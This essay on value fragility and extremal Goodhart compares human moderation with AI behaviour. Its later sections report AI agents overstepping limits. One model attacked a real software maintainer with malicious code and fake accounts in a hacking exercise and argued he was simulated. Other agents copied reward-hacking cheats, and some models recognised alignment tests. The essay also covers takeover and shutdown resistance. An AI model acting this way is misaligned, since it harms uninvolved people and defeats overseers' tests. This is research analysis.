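Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, argued in 2018 that people probably share two weaknesses of machine-learning systems. These systems can fail badly in situations unlike those they trained on, and they can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly for that purpose. Human values also formed under a narrow range of conditions. Dai once thought of human failures as rare exceptions, like bugs in a program, but he came to think it more likely that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly outside it.

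If so, an AI that faithfully serves its users could still cause disaster. Dai worries that it might give people so much power so quickly that their moral thinking couldn't keep up, or offer them things that part of their minds couldn't resist. While looking for what people like most, it might find whatever best exploits the flaws in their judgement. This weakens Turner's reply that people don't search for errors in their own values, because an AI might find those errors even if its users never look for them.

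One alignment researcher replied that Dai's analogy is weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand something well enough. Such reasoning has also worked far from the conditions in which it evolved. Dai granted that people might eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and friendly company, but he thought they could be wrong for a long time and that some false arguments might be extremely persuasive. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but they often err in the same direction because the same wishes bias both. Dai suggested that human manipulators had already got past this safeguard in cults and Nazism.

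Another reply was that the problem can wait, because better-equipped people can work on it later as AI improves. Dai answered that researchers should at least acknowledge that it exists. A third researcher agreed that some situations make people behave badly, but doubted that the comparison with software helps much in finding a remedy, because the remedies available for people and for software are so different.

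The Swedish results count slightly against Dai, since a sudden change in people's circumstances barely affected their habits. But a Swede who wins a million kronor still lives in a familiar world, with the same friends and shops. The leaders in Bendahan's experiments were also in a familiar situation, and many of them broke their own standard within minutes.

### One person's values at full power

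The argument for value fragility also applies to differences between people's values. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would accept futures that Yudkowsky considers ruined, such as one experience repeated endlessly or a life in a simulation without contact with reality. If they still accepted such futures after long reflection, Yudkowsky's argument implies that they would be about as dangerous to him as a machine that wants paperclips.

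Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city, then end on opposite sides of the region. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put rules first agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because they all built their systems to fit such everyday cases. Giving one of these people unlimited power would be like riding to the end of the line, where their system could disagree sharply with the others.

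People's values might still converge if everyone thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky argues that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong values, so its values could settle almost anywhere. Carlsmith points out that the world doesn't correct people's values either. People also want many things for themselves and their families, so two egoists with identical minds could disagree about who should get everything. A rich enough person might satisfy these wants and then be free to care about strangers. But if that happens to people, developers might be able to give an AI wants that are just as easy to satisfy.

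Carlsmith is wary of asking how good a future each person would make with unlimited power, because any single agent remaking the universe would be frightening. Checks and balances already protect people from one another's values, so he sees much of the alignment problem as a question about the balance of power. He adds that a world of many competing AI systems wouldn't be safe just because none of them ruled it. If none of the systems cared about people, and people had nothing to trade and no way to defend themselves, people would probably fare badly.

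A reader objected to a stronger claim that the argument seems to suggest, that adding powerful agents with different values always makes a person worse off. If that were true, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. But the reader doubted that a selfish person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, despite having ten times the share of power. The objection is a good one as long as the newcomers are about as strong as everyone else and gain from trade. The reader accepted that it would not apply to AI systems that were warlike or united against humans.

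### How much power anyone has had

The largest prize in the Swedish health survey was worth almost $1.6 million, or more than sixty years of the median Swede's after-tax income. Some American jackpot winners have received hundreds of millions of dollars, but there are too few of them to study in the same way, and even they could buy only what other people were willing to sell.

Rulers have come closer than lottery winners to the kind of power assumed in the argument about AI, though not very close. Mao governed about a fifth of the world's people, but he couldn't redesign human desires or live for centuries, and he could act only through officials who might deceive him. The agent in Yudkowsky's argument can rearrange matter on a vast scale and doesn't need anyone's cooperation. We would have to extrapolate from people who never had anything similar to say how a person would use that power.

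The need for cooperation has probably been the most important limit on rulers. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, tax collectors and clerks, any of whom could stop obeying. Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled Romania for 24 years when the army turned against him on 22 December 1989, and a firing squad shot him three days later.

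## Many values or weak optimization

Soldiers eventually stopped Ceaușescu, but most people live moderately without armed force. There are three common explanations. People may care about many things, so they stop pursuing money to sleep or spend time with others. They may have too little power to push any one aim to a harmful extreme. Or other people may hold them back through laws, competition and disapproval.

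All three explanations are consistent with what we see in ordinary life, so we can't use it to determine which matters most. They predict different outcomes when someone gains power or escapes other people's control, and a simple mathematical model makes the differences clear.

### Two goods and a limited budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a robot an incomplete list of what she wants. In its example, the designers of a website that ranks posts care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, the variety of posts and the wellbeing of the community. Because users have limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100. The best ranking scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. But revenue and interactions are easier to measure, so the designers have the system maximize only those.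 The total of all four scores rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. If the two neglected scores drop to zero, the total ends at about 14.

As long as variety is above its lowest possible level, the system can score higher by its own measure if it reduces variety a little and uses the freed space for posts that bring in revenue. It therefore reaches its maximum only when variety can't fall any further. The same argument applies to a person who has limited resources and pursues only part of what she cares about.

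The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses a smaller example with two goods, x and y. He suggests happiness and beauty, but they could also be Nadia's career and her friendships. Her life is worth x + y, neither good can go below zero, and she can afford any combination that satisfies

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a good therefore costs twice as much as the one before. The best combination is about 3.32 units of each good, for a total value of 6.64.

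Suppose Nadia starts with 3 of each, for a total value of 6, and then pursues only her career. She has some spare time and energy, so at first she can raise x without giving up any friends. Once she has used these up, every gain in x reduces y.

| Career (x) | Friendships (y) | Worth of her life (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 3.80 | 2.60 | 6.40 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
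| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The last quarter of a unit of career costs her two units of friendship. Yet if she had run out of power at 3.58, her life would have been worth 6.58, almost as much as the 6.64 of someone who cared about both goods and balanced them perfectly. An observer could easily mistake a weak single-minded person for a balanced one. (The table assumes that she uses her spare time first. Neth's argument doesn't require this, and someone who neglected her friends from the first day would be worse off much sooner.)

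### When a single aim does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that, under a technical condition, pursuing an incomplete list eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. Neth objects that the theorem guarantees harm only if the neglected goods can fall far enough, and the number of friends Nadia has can't fall below zero. He also objects that the condition rules out any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two conditions of his own.

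Minimal Balance holds if, in every best attainable outcome, at least one neglected good is above its minimum. Nadia's best outcome includes 3.32 of friendship, so the condition holds, and she can't reach that outcome by pursuing only her career, which leaves her 2.39 short. Neth points out that working out one's true values has drawbacks too, so if they outweigh the 2.39 she would gain, she would be better off pursuing her career alone.

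Actual Balance is stricter because it compares the result with the starting point. It holds if some neglected good starts above its minimum and every attainable outcome with that good at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Nadia's best outcome without friends is worth 4.25. She starts with 3 of each good, worth 6, so she satisfies the condition and ends up worse off.

If she had started with 2 of each, for a life worth 4, Actual Balance would fail. She could raise her career to 4 without losing a friend, making her life worth 6, but its value would fall to 4.25 as she kept pushing. She would end up slightly better off than she began, but much worse off than if she had stopped earlier. In this model, pursuing a single aim is most dangerous for people who already have a lot to lose.

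### What should happen as power grows

If people are moderate because they have many values, extra power should do them good. If Nadia wants both goods, she moves to 6.64 and stays there. Real people's values are less exact, so suppose she puts too much weight on her career. Neth mentions proxies of this kind, in which someone has the right goods but the wrong weights, and sets them aside. In his example they are fairly safe. If Nadia cares twice as much about her career as about her friends, unlimited power takes her to 3.74 for career and 2.74 for friends, worth 6.47. If she cares four times as much, she ends at 4 and 2, worth exactly what she had at the start, and only a greater imbalance leaves her worse off.

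That helps the optimists, because it suggests that caring somewhat wrongly is much less harmful than not caring at all. But it depends on her having to give up more of one good for each further gain in the other. If she could always trade one unit of friendship for one unit of career, even a slight preference for her career would lead her to give up friendship altogether, unless she also cared less about each further success. She also has to keep both values in mind. In Kruglanski's account of extremism, one need suppresses the others, so this protection is lost.

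If people are moderate because they are weak optimizers, more power should help them at first and then harm them, even if their friends, laws and rivals stay the same. If Nadia cared only about her career, she would be safe at 3.58 and in trouble at 4.2.

Restraint can also come from other people. Suppose Nadia cares only about her career, but her friends and employer won't let her friendships fall below 2. However ambitious she is, she stops with her career at 4 and her friendships at 2, a life worth 6. Extra power changes nothing until she has enough to override the people restraining her, and then the value of her life drops to 4.25. Neth notes that limited control over the world might prevent proxy failure, but thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

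### Comparing the cases

These predictions suggest looking for cases in which one thing changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

| Case | What changed | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | Couples could have sex without having children | Fewer births, with little regret | None of the three, since few users failed by their own values |
| Turner and his brother | Nothing | Days out usually go well | Fits all three |
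| Rats taking cocaine | Sweet water or another rat became available | Most stopped choosing cocaine | Many values |
| Coca leaf and crack | The same drug reached the brain faster | Users found it harder to resist | Weak optimization |
| Earning chocolates | Each chocolate took less work | People earned over twice what they ate | Weak optimization |
| Social media | Companies refined the apps to hold attention | Poor self-control caused about 31% of use | Weak optimization |
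| Competitive debating | Speakers gained practice at building arguments | They became less biased about facts | Counts against weak optimization |
| Great Leap Forward | The state silenced critics and closed markets | Famine | Outside restraint |
| Brazilian mayors | Some could not run for re-election | They misused more money | Outside restraint |
| Swedish lotteries | Winners had more money but the same laws and friends | Their habits barely changed | Many values or outside restraint |
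| Student leaders | They controlled more people's payments and had more options | More of them broke their own stated standard | Weak optimization |

No single explanation accounts for the whole table. People seem to cope well with extra resources they can spend on anything, such as a lottery prize, but worse when one particular reward becomes stronger or cheaper, as with crack. The second case is closer to pushing a proxy in Neth's model.

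The last column is only a rough guide, because weak optimization can also explain the lottery results. The winners might be like Nadia between 3 and 3.58, with enough money to improve their lives but too little to ruin them. To rule this out, we would need to know where the peak is, and nobody knows that for a whole life. Hsee's experiment with jokes is a rare case where the researchers knew the best number. When rewards took little effort to earn, people went well past that number, but thinking beforehand about how many jokes they wanted kept them close to it.

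It is also hard to separate the effect of having many values from the effect of outside restraint. A lottery winner may limit his drinking because he loves his wife or because she would complain. The mayors' behavior is easier to interpret, since losing the chance of re-election removed a check on them without obviously changing what they cared about. But their thefts mainly harmed other people, so they provide little evidence about whether people ruin what they themselves value.

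### People who set out to maximize

Most people have never committed to a single aim, but some try to. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders. In September 2022 he warned his fellow members in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* that maximizing something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless they are sure they have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists can't be sure, because they can't define or measure the quantity they are trying to maximize, and they don't agree about it.

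Karnofsky described what would happen if effective altruists fully embraced the idea of doing the most good possible. Those who think a larger future population is better would be in bitter conflict with those who think it is worse. Many would lie or break promises whenever it seemed to do more good. They would also be bad friends, because helping someone through a difficult week rarely looks like the best use of time.

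He thought effective altruists mostly avoided this because they were ordinary people with "a broad and mixed set of values". He observed that their writing was more extreme than their behaviour. They typically chose a worthwhile job, gave an unusual amount to carefully chosen charities, perhaps stopped eating meat, and otherwise lived much as they would have anyway. This is the many-values explanation, applied to people whose stated principles favour a narrower set.

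A commenter on the essay gave a longer list of reasons for moderation. Some were additional values, such as wanting a family and a normal social life. Others were closer to outside restraint, such as wanting other people's approval, pressure not to embarrass the movement, and fear of being badly wrong when nobody else is. The commenter thought these pressures were stronger than the pull towards extremism, and worried that people would forget why maximizing matters.

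A committed maximizer can also reply that Karnofsky has described people who maximize badly. If lying and neglecting friends do more harm than good, someone who maximized well would avoid both. Karnofsky agreed that such behaviour would probably defeat most of the movement's aims, but he doubted that anyone could argue this convincingly enough to keep everybody honest. He added that urging thousands of people to pursue a goal without limit may set the goal back, even if one ideal person could pursue it safely. That seems right, and it is the same problem as having an imperfect estimate of the best option. People who calculate when to break a promise will sometimes get it wrong, probably in their own favour.

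Two months after Karnofsky's essay appeared, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist who had set out to get rich so that he could give the money away. In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, whether a strict utilitarian should be neutral about risks to the welfare of society. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt strongly about it.

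Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. He raised a few doubts about the set-up, then agreed to take the hypothetical as given. When Cowen said repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He defended playing, though he never quite said he would.

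Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The chance that anything survives falls by almost half.

| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that any survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | about 1 in 840 |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 in 10³⁰ |

After 100 rounds, all of the expected value comes from the outcome in which he has won every round and there are about 10³⁰ Earths. Someone who really values a possible world in proportion to its size and probability should accept this. Most people would take it as a sign that expected value no longer tracked what they wanted from it, which is a good description of extremal Goodhart.

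Prosecutors showed that Alameda Research, a trading firm Sam Bankman-Fried had also founded, had been spending FTX customers' money. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that a federal court upheld the conviction in June. At the sentencing, his lawyer argued that he made decisions using maths and without malice. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), the prosecutor replied that Bankman-Fried would therefore do it again if he thought the maths justified it.

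The judge, Lewis Kaplan, seemed to agree. He kept returning to testimony from Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, that Bankman-Fried would happily flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world twice as good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). (If the coin is fair and the world becomes exactly twice as good, the expected gain is zero, so even his own method gives no reason to flip it.) Kaplan said Bankman-Fried had run his companies the same way, weighing the chance of getting caught against the chance of large gains.

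William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, has a different explanation. According to Axios (2024), he was persuaded by a book by Eugene Soltes, which argues that white-collar criminals often slide into embezzlement without meaning to. On this reading, Bankman-Fried's losses built up like Nadia's, and his views about expected value had little to do with them. But Axios also reports Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried told Alameda to start taking customers' money well before the cryptocurrency markets were under strain, which fits Kaplan's reading better.

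It is still hard to say whether Bankman-Fried failed by his own values. He told the court that he had thrown away something beautiful and that it haunted him every day, but he was speaking to a judge who was about to sentence him and had concluded that he lied under oath. A risk-neutral person can also lose a bet without having been wrong to make it. But he had wanted to give billions away, and fraud put his ability to do that at risk.

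His case doesn't show which of the three explanations is right either, because he was unusually single-minded, had a great deal of money and faced few people able to overrule him. MacAskill concluded that he should always encourage ordinary corporate governance in anything he is involved with, which amounts to relying on outside restraint. Karnofsky later said that he would be less reassuring about how well effective altruists avoid the dangers he had described.

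### Stopping at good enough

Another way of choosing is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon named in 1956. A satisficer looks for an option that meets some standard, then stops. This causes moderation in a different way from weakness, because a satisficer stops even when she could go further. If Nadia wants a career worth 3.5 and nothing more, she can stop at 3.5 and 3, for a total of 6.5, however much power she has.

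That depends on the standard. If she had set it at 4.2, she would end up with 4.9. The standard also doesn't cover her friendships, so a career of 3.5 with no friendships would meet it, even though that life would be worth only 3.5. Someone who makes small improvements to her current life will probably stop before she loses much. But a very powerful agent choosing among all attainable outcomes would have no reason to prefer the one that includes friends. Satisficing therefore protects people partly because they start from tolerable lives and change them gradually.

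The essay *Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* recommends treating joy as a measurement instead of a target. A person who enjoys something can take her enjoyment as evidence that it is good for her, without trying to maximize it. But she shouldn't ignore her feelings either. In the essay's deliberately foolish example, someone reasons that sweetness evolved only to keep the body fuelled, that olive oil is cheap fuel, and that she can live on olive oil and vitamins if she ignores her cravings. The cravings are a warning that her theory has left something out. The essay suggests predicting, before any such experiment, which cravings it will cause, and stopping if the prediction is wrong. It concedes that this offers no answer for an agent with unlimited optimization power.

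Neth discusses a similar policy, which he calls chill optimization. Nadia would pursue her career until her life as a whole seemed to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better aim. She wouldn't need to measure the value of friendship, only to notice whether her life was getting better or worse. A person who cared about nothing except her career would have no such sense of her life as a whole, so the policy relies on having other values, even if they rarely affect what she does. Nadia may also stop too late, because her friends could drift away for a year before she notices.

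In 2006 Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz reported that graduating students who scored high on a questionnaire about always seeking the best option found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher than other students', but were less satisfied with those jobs. The higher salaries and lower satisfaction look like a mild proxy failure. But anxious students may be more likely both to keep searching and to feel dissatisfied, and other psychologists have argued that the questionnaire measures indecision as well as high standards.

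The philosopher Toby Ord, another founder of effective altruism, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Bankman-Fried seemed to be an example of someone whose bad character leads him to do great harm as he scales up his impact. Ord has recommended something like satisficing, in which altruists might aim to do most of the good they can instead of the most good. This gives up a little good but leaves room to keep promises and look after friends, which seems sensible for anyone who might have misjudged what the most good is.

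### When several values fail together

The many-values explanation assumes that when one value goes wrong, others are still working. But all of a person's values might be imperfect in the same way. Suppose that Nadia's life includes a third good, her health, on the same terms as the others, so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 20

She starts with 2.5 each of career, friendships and health, for a total value of 7.5. She pursues her career and friendships but ignores her health. With unlimited optimization power, she ends with about 3.25 each of career and friendships and no health, for a total of 6.5. That is much better than the 4.17 she would reach by pursuing only her career, but worse than where she started.

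In Choi's experiments, managers paid on several measures were less likely to mistake the measures for the strategy. Neth accepts that using several proxies can help, and notes that machine-learning engineers do this, but any set of proxies will still miss whatever nobody can measure. The problem is worse if the proxies reward the same behaviour. Nadia may want a higher salary, a better title and her boss's praise, and all three are reasons to stay late.

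A critic of shard theory, discussing how to train an AI to value diamonds, objected that if each of an agent's values is only a rough proxy, some actions probably exploit all of them at once, because conditions that make one proxy fail tend to make others fail too. Exploiting only some of the values could be enough, because a group of values that fail together will effectively determine the agent's decisions if it has enough influence over them.

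A supporter replied with an example of an agent that values diamonds but has an odd flaw that would make a plan to grow bacteria in diamond-shaped patterns on the third Tuesday of the year enormously appealing to it. The agent knows about the flaw and can foresee that if it considered the plan in detail, it would choose it and get no diamonds, so it doesn't consider it. Another reply was that small errors produce tastes rather than disasters. An AI trained by people who admire jewellery might prefer polished diamonds to rough ones, which would hardly matter.

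The bacteria example works only because the agent can recognize the flaw, which requires some standard that the flaw hasn't affected. If every standard it could use to judge the plan had gone wrong in the same way, the plan would look good. So the supporter's reply shows how partly independent values can protect one another, but not that an agent's values will be independent enough to do so.

Human values are probably more independent of one another than a typical set of measures, because they come from such different sources. A promotion doesn't make Nadia less tired or make her miss her friends any less. But if her colleagues are her only friends, her flat comes with the job and she has started to judge herself by her title, then nearly everything she wants depends on pleasing the same people at work. Officials in the Great Leap Forward were in a more extreme position, since their careers,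 reputations and safety all depended on the harvest they reported.

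## What carries over to AI

Hunger, affection and ambition have such different origins that they seldom all mislead a person in the same way. An AI system may lack this protection because its developers shape nearly everything it does in one course of training. They first train a neural network to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then reinforce the responses that human graders or automatic tests score highly. If the tests reward the wrong thing, little besides what the network learned from the text can correct the error.

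### Rewards and borrowed concepts

Turner and Pope rely most on one similarity between people and AI, which is that both learn by reinforcement. They expect that if reinforcement gives people contextual values, it can give a neural network contextual values too. On this view, such values are enough, and developers don't have to specify human values exactly.

AI training is less like human development in what it reinforces. A child's reward circuitry responds to food, warmth, company and praise. Much of the training that turns a text predictor into a working agent rewards it only for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This is more like paying teachers a bonus when their students get high marks than like raising a child. However, developers can change a reward when they dislike its effects, whereas parents cannot adjust a child's dopamine. Reinforcement therefore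 supports the optimists' case only if developers reward a wide enough range of behaviour and notice when they have got a reward wrong.

AI systems also learn human concepts from human text, which Carlsmith finds encouraging, but understanding a concept doesn't ensure that a model will act on it. In *ManagerBench* (2025), language models rated which of two options was more harmful, and their ratings were close to people's, but many still chose the harmful option when it served their assigned goal. Bendahan's student leaders similarly named the responsible choice and then took the money. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 economic cases where a user, someone else or the model's own performance target created pressure to do harm. The models committed safety violations in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. Human writing also contains many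 excuses, so what a model learns from it could make its behaviour better or worse.

### An attack that the model called harmful

The closest parallel to akrasia, acting against one's own judgement, comes from a July 2026 hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.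 It described the maintainer as a "persona" in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode with a simulator in place of the internet. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about its target.

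When asked, Mythos 5 usually said after about four edits that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. This result depends partly on the question, because for three of the six, the gap between answers and actions nearly vanished when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

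This looks like akrasia but may be closer to Nadia's evenings at the office, because the model gave its judgement when asked and may not have made it while acting. Depending on the model, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked. In the other runs, it may not have considered such harm at all.

Rationalization is the better comparison for the runs in which Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated. When the researchers asked the models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of plainly bad argument in the answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that an exercise must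 have a solution and that other routes looked blocked, so this route must be the intended one. Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The longer it worked, the more likely it became to call the maintainer simulated, much as debaters come to believe the side they have to argue.

The causes may still be different. People often rationalize to protect a wish or a flattering picture of themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, because finishing tasks earns reward. They admit that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know the details of the training. A simpler possibility is that the model wrongly assumed its target was simulated because most targets in hacking exercises are. The model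 persisted after 16 corrections, which counts against this explanation.

The replay complicates Turner and Pope's view, though it doesn't contradict it. A value that operates only in some contexts can fail in the one where it matters. Mythos 5 apparently cared about strangers when answering questions and much less when it was deep in a task. Turner's kind man could stay away from the holiday home that brought out the worst in him, but an AI agent has less chance to avoid such situations, because other people choose its tasks.

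### Weakness that looks like restraint

Greater search power favours the pessimists more than any other difference does, because a system that tries more options is more likely to find a harmful one that works. Järviniemi's team also ran eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would attack an outsider, and what stopped it when it didn't.

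| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
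| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5's seems to be mostly a result of weakness. It is like a Nadia who cares only about her career and has run out of power before losing any friends. GPT-5.5's successors attacked in 7% and then 32% of runs, and the researchers think growing ability may partly explain the rise. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this, since they think good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

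Anthropic's later models attacked less often, so greater ability doesn't have to mean more attacks. But these models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may be better at recognizing a test, in which case their restraint resembles that of a mayor who faces re-election. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the simulator was making up the results it saw, so it might behave differently if it thought the consequences were real. The reasons in the table also all come from the models' own reasoning, which may not show what actually stopped them.

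### Many copies of one mind

People differ in temperament and history, which is one reason most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it. But a company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and whatever tempts one copy is likely to tempt the others.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, labeled as accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

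This recalls the Chinese officials who matched one another's harvest claims, but the agents had no careers to protect and nobody to fear. Vaid suggests that agents may take a cheat's acceptance as permission, or that the cheat may simply show them a method that works when honest code can't. When lone agents with nothing to copy read one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who hadn't read it, which suggests that they took it as permission. Yet when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated, which suggests that the method mattered too.

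Other results favour the optimists. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. Warnings from honest teammates also helped. When a record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after a teammate posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat: 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, so the exact rates may not hold for other models.

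The cheating also had a less lasting effect than a drug does. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. Developers can discard a bad conversation because using a model doesn't change it, whereas an addict can't discard a brain that a drug has changed. Later training a model on the accepted cheats would remove this advantage, though Vaid leaves open whether it would produce lasting misbehaviour.

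Copies also help researchers. Nobody can rerun Nadia's three years with one sentence changed, but Järviniemi's team could replay one model's attack hundreds of times with different facts in its summary. This makes it much easier to find which facts affect a model's behaviour. It doesn't fully reveal the goal behind that behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation.

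### No body to satisfy

People stop partly because they get full, tired or bored. Hsee's participants earned chocolates until they were tired, then stopped. An AI agent doesn't tire, so the same carelessness might continue for as long as someone keeps it running. But it also lacks motives that lead to some of the worst human conduct, such as avoiding withdrawal symptoms, saving for old age or enriching a family.

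Developers could try to supply the missing limits by giving AI systems goals that can be satisfied. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested language models on such goals in simple simulations. In some, the model had to keep several quantities near their target levels, as a body does with temperature and water. The models seemed to understand the task and often did well for a long time, but in some runs they then began to maximize one quantity and neglect the rest, and they seldom recovered. This resembles Kruglanski's extremist, in whom one need suppresses the others. However, language models also tend to continue patterns in their recent output, so a few increases in a row might lead to more without anything like a need behind them.

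*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found a different failure in reinforcement learning agents. In each of two tasks, the agents could also earn a capped reward for relieving simulated needs. In both, they relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. Agents that could refill the reward themselves did worse than agents with no such reward. A modest penalty for each refill was enough to bring them back to the task, much as small vouchers drew some patients away from cocaine. So a cap prevents endless accumulation, but an agent may still settle for the proxy and do nothing else of value.

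Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that satiable goals would help much. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, they argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended. That one preference would make the whole mixture impossible to satisfy, because the AI could always do slightly better by using a little more matter and energy.

### An AI that refuses

Carlsmith replies that an agent can have an open-ended preference without being willing to do anything to satisfy it. Most people would always like a little more money, but very few rob banks, because they think robbery is wrong and expect to get caught. An AI might also object to the means of seizing power or fear the consequences of failing. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would be so easy for an AI that any benefit would make it worthwhile. That may be true of a vastly superior system,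 but it is less plausible for the moderately capable ones he cares most about, since people can still restrict what those systems can do.

He accepts, for the sake of argument, that value is fragile. He expects that even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over, because it could do more good that way. He therefore wants developers to aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

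This aim should tolerate more error. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that can classify unfamiliar photographs of cats well enough even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from a person's. Producing the most cat-like image possible requires a much more accurate concept, because the search for that image would exploit every difference. Moral rules mostly work like classification. An honest woman rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. A colleague with a slightly different concept of honesty will disagree with her about some strange cases, but that is no reason to expect the colleague to embezzle.

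That seems to be the best available answer to the extremal Goodhart argument, because it removes the search for a maximum instead of relying on the maximum being good. But Carlsmith sees two serious difficulties. An AI pursuing a long-term goal may find a harmful route that none of its prohibitions cover. Each prohibition also needs the right weight, since a weak one fails under pressure and a very strong one may make the system too cautious to be useful.

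Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would have more options. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but avoidable. Developers could raise a system's abilities while it has no dangerous options, then test it at its new level before giving it any. He still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives, and hopes earlier systems will help find an alternative.

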